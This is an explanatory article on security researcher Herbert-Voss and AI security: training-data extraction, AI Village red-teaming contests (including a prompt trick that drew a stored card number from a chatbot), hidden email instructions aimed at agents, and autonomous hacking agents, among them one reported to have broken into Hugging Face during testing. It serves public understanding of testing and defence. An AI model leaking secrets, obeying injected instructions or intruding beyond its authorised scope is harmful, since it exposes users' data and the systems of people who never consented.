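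His usual advice to hide precise numbers from users would only partly help. Without probabilities, an attacker would find it harder to tell memorised passages from the rest of the model's output. But the model would still generate them, and ordinary users could come across them. The researchers found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's writing that OpenAI itself had published.

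The 2019 talk also suggests a fair criticism of the experiment, which is that GPT-2 learned from public web pages, so anyone who wanted the contact details could have found nearly all of them with a search engine. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly for this reason, to avoid doing harm. The attack becomes worthwhile when the training text is private. If the dental practice trained a chatbot on patients' emails and put it on its website, the chatbot might be the easiest way to read those emails.

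*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extended the work to ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to act as a chat assistant and refuse some requests, but refusing a request does not remove memorised text from the model. The exact rates for GPT-2 are probably a poor guide to today's models, which differ greatly in size, data and training.

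### Proposals for outside testing

Even a good test does little for the public if the developer decides who runs it and keeps the results private. A report by Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem in April 2020. Herbert-Voss was one of its many co-authors, so its proposals are not necessarily his, though they fit well with his work.

The report recommends that AI developers run red-team exercises and share their methods. Few developers had staff who understood threat modelling or adversarial machine learning, so the report suggests a community of specialists from several organisations. Smaller companies could then benefit from testers they could not afford alone. Competitors would need a way to protect trade secrets, which would be especially hard in a field such as self-driving cars. Testers who all learn the same methods may also miss the same flaws.

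A second proposal extends bug bounties to bias and safety. A company would pay outsiders who showed, for example, that its software treats patients differently by race. Such a flaw may have no quick fix, but Brundage and colleagues argue that a company might still pay for the report because users benefit from knowing a system's limits. They warn that badly designed rewards could draw people into unhelpful work.

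The report also calls for developers to publish *incidents*, cases where an AI system behaved unexpectedly and caused harm or could have done. A company that does so bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors learn from the mistake. The report therefore suggests that a neutral organisation collect incidents in confidence and remove the names.

Companies have taken up red teaming most readily. *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2023) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies with AI red teams. Twitter tried the bounty idea in 2021 and announced the winners of its "Ethics Bug Bounty" at DEF CON, according to AI Village's programme. Public collections of incidents have also grown, and a guest on the podcast Practical AI described a database with more than a thousand records. But a database can grow from press reports alone, and the harder part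 of the proposal was getting companies to volunteer their own failures.

### The AI Village

Volunteers at DEF CON run "villages", areas devoted to subjects such as lock-picking. The AI Village opened in August 2018 with talks, exhibits and a contest of about 50 puzzles on attacking and using machine learning. In the recording of its *Opening Remarks*, the organisers introduce Herbert-Voss as one of the core team, and he says he looks forward to attacking AI and using it for hacking. That year's programme also included his talk on model hardening.

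Herbert-Voss's biographies call him a co-founder and co-organiser of AI Village. AI Village now names only Sven Cattell, a mathematician and data scientist, as its founder and says he has run it ever since. Endgame (2018), the security company where Cattell then worked, also described itself as one of the founding organisers. Herbert-Voss's claim is reasonable, since he was on the core team from the first day, but Cattell has the stronger claim to have led the village.

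### The 2023 Generative Red Team challenge

At its best-known event, held at DEF CON in August 2023, the village invited the public to attack chatbots. Cattell was the main organiser. No public account gives Herbert-Voss a role in it. Kasten reports in *AI needs wizards* that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported the event. Siva Kumar puts attendance at more than 2,500.

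Each player had 50 minutes to choose tasks from a list and try to make a model break its rules. Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming* describes how players sent successful conversations to human judges, who awarded points. Beginners' tasks earned about 20 points, harder tasks earned more, and the leaders won prizes. NPR reported that one student got a credit card number by telling the model that the stored number was the student's name, then asking for the name.

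The trick worked and required no technical training. It shows that the model did not reliably keep a secret, but not how a thief would have reached a real customer's card. The points also influenced what people looked for. *Cultural Red Teaming* notes that players have no incentive to attempt a task worth no points, so the contest was a poor guide to flaws its designers left off the list.

The village wanted to go beyond one-off ways around a model's safeguards, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers w Generative Red Team*, Cattell, Chowdhury and Carson aimed to increase the number of people able to evaluate language models. The event probably helped with that because so many people took part. But CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) later described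 the event as a set of widely accessible challenges in manipulating prompts.

The sharpest criticism came from Cattell himself, who called the event "misnamed" in a 2024 talk summarised by the newsletter tl;dr sec. He said some of the new AI red teamers protect a company's brand by making it harder to get offensive text from a model, while others test for bias. He did not consider this work red teaming, because it doesn't involve an adversary. Both activities can still be useful. A conventional security test might miss a chatbot's racist answers to patients, which are a serious problem even if nobody set out to cause them.

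The village changed the format in 2024 to resemble a formal evaluation. Nearly 500 people took part, and even newcomers found flaws, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Cattell nevertheless concluded that the public could not properly red-team a model, because developers' documentation of what their models should do was fragmented. Testers need an agreed statement of correct behaviour to report a flaw. The researchers asked for a shared system for recording AI flaws, like the one used for ordinary software vulnerabilities since 1999.

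Prompting a language model is closer to a security test when the model can act. AI Village announced on its *Events* page a new poster track on attacks against AI agents for DEF CON in August 2026. If the dental practice lets an agent read incoming email and open patients' records, a stranger could hide instructions for the agent among ordinary questions in an email. To test for this, a red team would have to find out which records the agent can open, who can send it email and whether anyone checks what it sends back.

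## Automated hacking and whether it helps attackers or defenders

An AI agent that can read email and open records can also look for ways into other people's systems. Herbert-Voss expects attackers to run such agents around the clock, and thinks companies should run the same kind of agent against their own systems first. His company sells such an agent, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

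### The case for continuous testing

Suppose developers change a company's software every week, while human testers examine it twice a year. An attacker's agents can test each new version the day it appears, so the company may learn of a flaw months after a criminal could have found it. Continuous testing would close most of that gap, but few companies could afford to have people do it. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that customers should treat security testing "not as a project, but as a permanent capability".

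According to TBPN Digest, he also argues that hacking won't get harder even if AI-written code becomes more secure, and that speed will be the decisive factor. The first claim seems too strong, since fewer flaws in the code should make at least some attacks harder. But many break-ins depend on a stolen password or a forgotten account, which better code does little to prevent. In research collected in Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026), identity or privilege played a part in 75% of completed investigations.

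*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar case from a more pessimistic premise, citing work that suggests agents will help attackers more than defenders. Existing defensive tools can list a system's vulnerabilities but struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. An agent that tries to exploit those vulnerabilities on systems the defender controls could show which ones an attacker would probably use.

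### How Sybil tests a running system

RunSybil's product, Sybil, divides the work among several agents. AppSec Santa, a directory of security products, describes a Discovery Agent that maps the system and an Attack Agent that checks whether suspected flaws are real. Other agents handle tasks such as exploring the system as a logged-in user. According to API Evangelist's *Runsybil*, Sybil works without the source code by default, but it can connect to a code repository and run a targeted test whenever developers submit a change.

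Other tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code Security, read the source code before a company deploys the software. This can cover parts of a program that an outsider would rarely reach, and it points to the line that needs repair. Testing the running system shows how the code behaves with its real settings, accounts and connected services.

The dental practice's website and image server, for example, might each rely on the other to check who owns an X-ray. Each program's code looks reasonable by itself, but a tester who logs in as one patient and asks for another's X-ray would find the problem in a minute. Herbert-Voss compared code analysis to studying dinosaur bones, which show the animal's structure but not its muscles, feathers or behaviour.

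Herbert-Voss told TBPN that most scanners miss authentication bugs, which are flaws in how a system checks who a user is. He said RunSybil has repeatedly found decade-old bugs of this kind and collected good bounties for them. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI testing project that suggests why automated tools might miss them. At one point, the project's agents spent 80% of their tokens (the units of text a model processes, which largely determine its cost) trying to log in. Once they could stay logged in, they began to reach flaws in how the system controls who can see what.

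RunSybil has published an example from a financial platform. Sybil exploited a fairly minor flaw, then used the access it gained to probe hidden parts of the system. There it found a second flaw that let anyone retrieve every customer's records with a single request, without logging in. A tool that ranked flaws one by one might have put the first near the bottom of its list. The company chose this example, so we can't tell from it how often Sybil does as well.

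Testing a live system can also damage it. In an episode on RunSybil's approach, the hosts of Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) called releasing a hacking agent in a customer's working systems "terrifying". They asked what would stop it from deleting files on a critical server or knocking a service offline. A customer could test a copy instead, but the copy may not have the same settings and accounts, which are much of the reason for testing a live system.

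### The Black Hat Asia keynote

On 24 April 2026, Herbert-Voss gave a keynote at Black Hat Asia in Singapore called "From Prompt Tricks to Autonomous Hackers". Black Hat had advertised it with a warning about continuous AI-driven attacks on the region. In the talk, however, he pushed back against predictions of doom and compared the moment to the arrival of fuzzing in the 2000s, according to a summary of Dark Reading's *Parsing Agentic Offensive Security's Existential Threat*.

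Fuzzing means finding flaws by feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and seeing which ones make it crash. It finds flaws far faster than a person could, but it also produces many crashes that are harmless or have the same cause, so someone has to work out which ones matter. Herbert-Voss expects that AI will likewise speed up discovery enormously, and that experts will still have to confirm the findings and judge their real-world effect.

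The comparison is useful, but a fuzzer only finds crashes, while an agent can also explain the flaw, write an exploit and combine it with others. Herbert-Voss acknowledged that Mythos can chain exploits by itself. An agent can also do the fuzzing. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes giving an OpenAI model the goal of finding bugs in zlib, a compression library that experts have already reviewed thoroughly. The model skipped the usual first step of reading the code and built tools to fuzz it instead, a choice of method that had been part of the expert's job.

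Herbert-Voss also said that the time from bug to exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. The figure needs a definition, because it could be an average over all flaws or describe only the fastest cases. ISACA's *Claude Mythos Is Redefining the Cyberthreat Landscape* is more cautious, reporting a fall from weeks or months to hours or days "in some workflows". The decline still matters to anyone who installs updates once a month, because a monthly update would nearly always arrive before an exploit that took five months but after one that took ten hours.

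Accounts of the keynote differ on how good Mythos is. According to the summary of Dark Reading's article, Herbert-Voss said that it shows major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. According to DigitalToday, a Korean news site relaying a report in The Register, he called it strong on everything from easy bugs to complex ones. The accounts could both be right if he meant that Mythos is good at both but has improved mainly on the easy ones, though neither includes that explanation.

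The evidence from people who used Mythos supports the more generous view. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in a single release of Firefox. Its post *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered*, excerpted by LWN, reports no category or complexity of flaw that humans could find and Mythos couldn't. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, but Mozilla made its comparison with humans after years of experience with the work of leading security researchers. ISACA's *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos* also describes a clear advance in difficult code auditing, but notes that outsiders can check less of Anthropic's evidence on closed-source software.

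### "Supralinear scaling"

Herbert-Voss attributed Mythos's strength to what he called supralinear scaling. As DigitalToday reports it, doubling data, computing and time has been quadrupling capabilities, whereas researchers had assumed that capabilities would grow in proportion to the inputs.

If that holds at every step, capability grows with the square of the input. Increasing the input eightfold takes three doublings, so capability grows by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Under the proportional rule, it would grow eightfold.

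The inputs need to be defined. If "computing" means the number of chips and "time" means how long they run, doubling both quadruples the amount of calculation, so a fourfold gain in capability would only be proportional to the increase in calculation.

Capability is even harder to define. A model that scores 40% on a test can't quadruple its score. Researchers could count the flaws a model finds, but the count depends on how many flaws the software contains. They could also measure how long a skilled person would need for the hardest task the model completes. That time might quadruple while the test score barely moves. ExploitGym, a large benchmark of agents' ability to develop exploits, shows what a defined measure might look like. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes how a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, developed it. To check Herbert-Voss's rule,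 researchers would have to run models with known training inputs on a test like this and see whether the results grow with the square of those inputs.

Published scaling laws don't settle whether automated hacking helps attackers or defenders, because they usually predict a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. In the GPT-3 paper, which Herbert-Voss co-wrote, this error is proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.048, so doubling the compute lowers the error by about 3% and multiplying it by eight lowers it by about 10%.

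Such small improvements can still mean large gains on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly triples the success rate, so a rule like Herbert-Voss's could hold for some tasks over some range. That would not mean that every capability grows that way, or that the growth continues.

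### Can open-weight models match Mythos?

Herbert-Voss's most contested claim in Singapore was that several open-weight models working together, with good *scaffolding*, can detect vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. Scaffolding is the software around the models that gives them tools, divides the work and checks the results. He added that different models catch different flaws.

Combining models can find more flaws, depending on how much their misses overlap. If each of three models finds 60% of the flaws in a program, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 94%. If they all miss the same flaws, they still find only 60%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, like the two cameras in Herbert-Voss's work on face recognition. The false alarms from the three models also add up.

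The best-known evidence on his side comes from AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company, which itself works on AI vulnerability discovery, gave small, cheap models tasks based on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models identified one of the flaws, but only one of the eight identified another, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The models also received hints that pointed them towards the right place, so they skipped much of the work Mythos had to do in searching real codebases.

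AISLE answers that cheap models can search everywhere. It compares them to a thousand adequate detectives, who will find more flaws than a single brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This could well work, but it depends on how often the models flag sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags 5% of the sound sections would bury that flaw among about 500 false alarms.

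Hadrian, a Dutch company that also sells automated penetration tests, has evidence from a less artificial setting. According to Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem*, it examined open-source applications with ordinary commercial models and found hundreds of issues within hours. That supports the view that scaffolding matters a great deal, though "issues" can range from trivial to serious.

The case is weaker for writing exploits, where the Firefox attacks and Epoch AI's review both pointed to a clear improvement with Mythos. Herbert-Voss's claim, as DigitalToday words it, is only about detection. It is plausible in that form, but it is not a reason to think Mythos added little.

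He also said that organisations needed open alternatives because Mythos was expensive and unlikely to be released. Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class less than seven weeks later, though its safeguards may still give professional testers a reason to prefer an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that people can properly supervise an agent only if they can see what it did and why, which is easier with open components. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it too has an interest in their use.

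Herbert-Voss's interests conflict. RunSybil builds scaffolding, so its product looks more valuable if scaffolding matters more than the model. But one of its investors is the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic partly owns, and Anthropic would hardly want customers to hear that free models can do the same job.

### How much expertise an attack needs

Defenders who have used the new models mostly agree with Herbert-Voss that experts are still needed. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the company got its best results when human experts and agents worked together and taught each other. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI reviews help the project's human reviewers but don't replace them.

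One person using AI agents can now attempt attacks that would once have taken a team, and may need less skill to do so. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork. In November 2026 the security company Acronis reported in *BOSSAI* that one operator had used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a criminal group that used three companies' models against Latin American banks. Acronis and Straiker both sell security products, and the organisations they describe as targets were not necessarily breached.

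One reason for the difference is that a defender has to spend time disproving a false report, while an attacker whose agent tries a flaw that isn't there can usually just try another. The attacker does risk detection, and Fadilpašić notes that the novice left gaping holes in his own work.

An incident in July 2026, less than three months after Herbert-Voss's keynote, further challenges the talk's scepticism about fully autonomous attacks. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that an AI agent broke into Hugging Face during security testing. Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company also said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

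In a smaller experiment in September, described in *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) used about 100 agents running on open-weight models to attack his own online accounts for five hours. The agents took over five accounts, three through software flaws and two by guessing passwords. They found no new flaws in other companies' software and did not reach his email, password manager or bank. This was one person's weekend project, and a well-funded attacker would have better models and more time. The results suggest that autonomous agents without expert help are already a danger to neglected accounts but less of one to well-protected accounts.

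### Who gains

Schneier has argued that automated hacking could help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published on his site, warns that attacks could happen too fast to leave defenders the time they have always had to patch their systems. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, also published there, argues that AI will eventually write more secure software, which will give defenders the advantage. The years before then could be bad for defenders.

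Much depends on how quickly developers fix flaws. Suppose a new flaw appears in a company's own software at a random time, the next test always finds it, and developers need three weeks to fix it.

| Testing | Average wait before discovery | Time to repair | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 26 weeks | 3 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Twice a year | 13 weeks | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Every day | Half a day | 3 weeks | About 3 weeks |
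| Every day, with faster repair | Half a day | 2 days | 2.5 days |

Moving from two tests a year to daily tests removes about four-fifths of the exposure, which strongly supports Herbert-Voss's position. After that, more testing removes almost no further exposure unless the company also repairs flaws faster. Ferguson, a security specialist quoted by Information Security Buzz, says defenders have consistently been losing on repair. He cites tests by the security company Forescout in which 93% of AI models failed to develop exploits a year earlier, whereas half now succeed by themselves.

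Automated systems are already finding vulnerabilities far faster than people are fixing them. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found were still unpatched when Anthropic described them. Virtualization Review reports that another automated system confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, 99.4% of them previously unreported. That averages fewer than four per project, but volunteers maintain many such projects, and every user has to install the update after a flaw is fixed.

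False alarms slow repair further. In the testing project that PentesterLab describes, about 80% of the raw findings were false. The team added an agent to disprove findings, which cut the share to about 60%. If that agent discarded no real flaws, reviewers who would have had 100 findings to read would have 50, and 30 of those would still be false. RunSybil says it validates every finding before a customer sees it. The quality of that validation probably matters more to a customer than the number of flaws Sybil can find.

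Defenders have a cost advantage when many people use the same software. One repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, while each attacker has to find a new way in. Owners of custom software lack this advantage because each has to pay for the whole search for flaws. Schneier and Lie also expect Mythos to be weakest on software unlike its training data, which would hinder defenders and all but the most expert attackers.

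Herbert-Voss predicted in Singapore that economic pressure would push security teams to adopt AI and that this would improve defences. This is most likely to happen at the large companies that RunSybil sells to. He told TBPN that people don't pay for security voluntarily, and that a ten-person startup already paying $20 to $200 a month for an AI tool will balk at paying more to secure what it builds. A dental practice would probably balk too, and an attacker's agents can try to break into its website for very little money.
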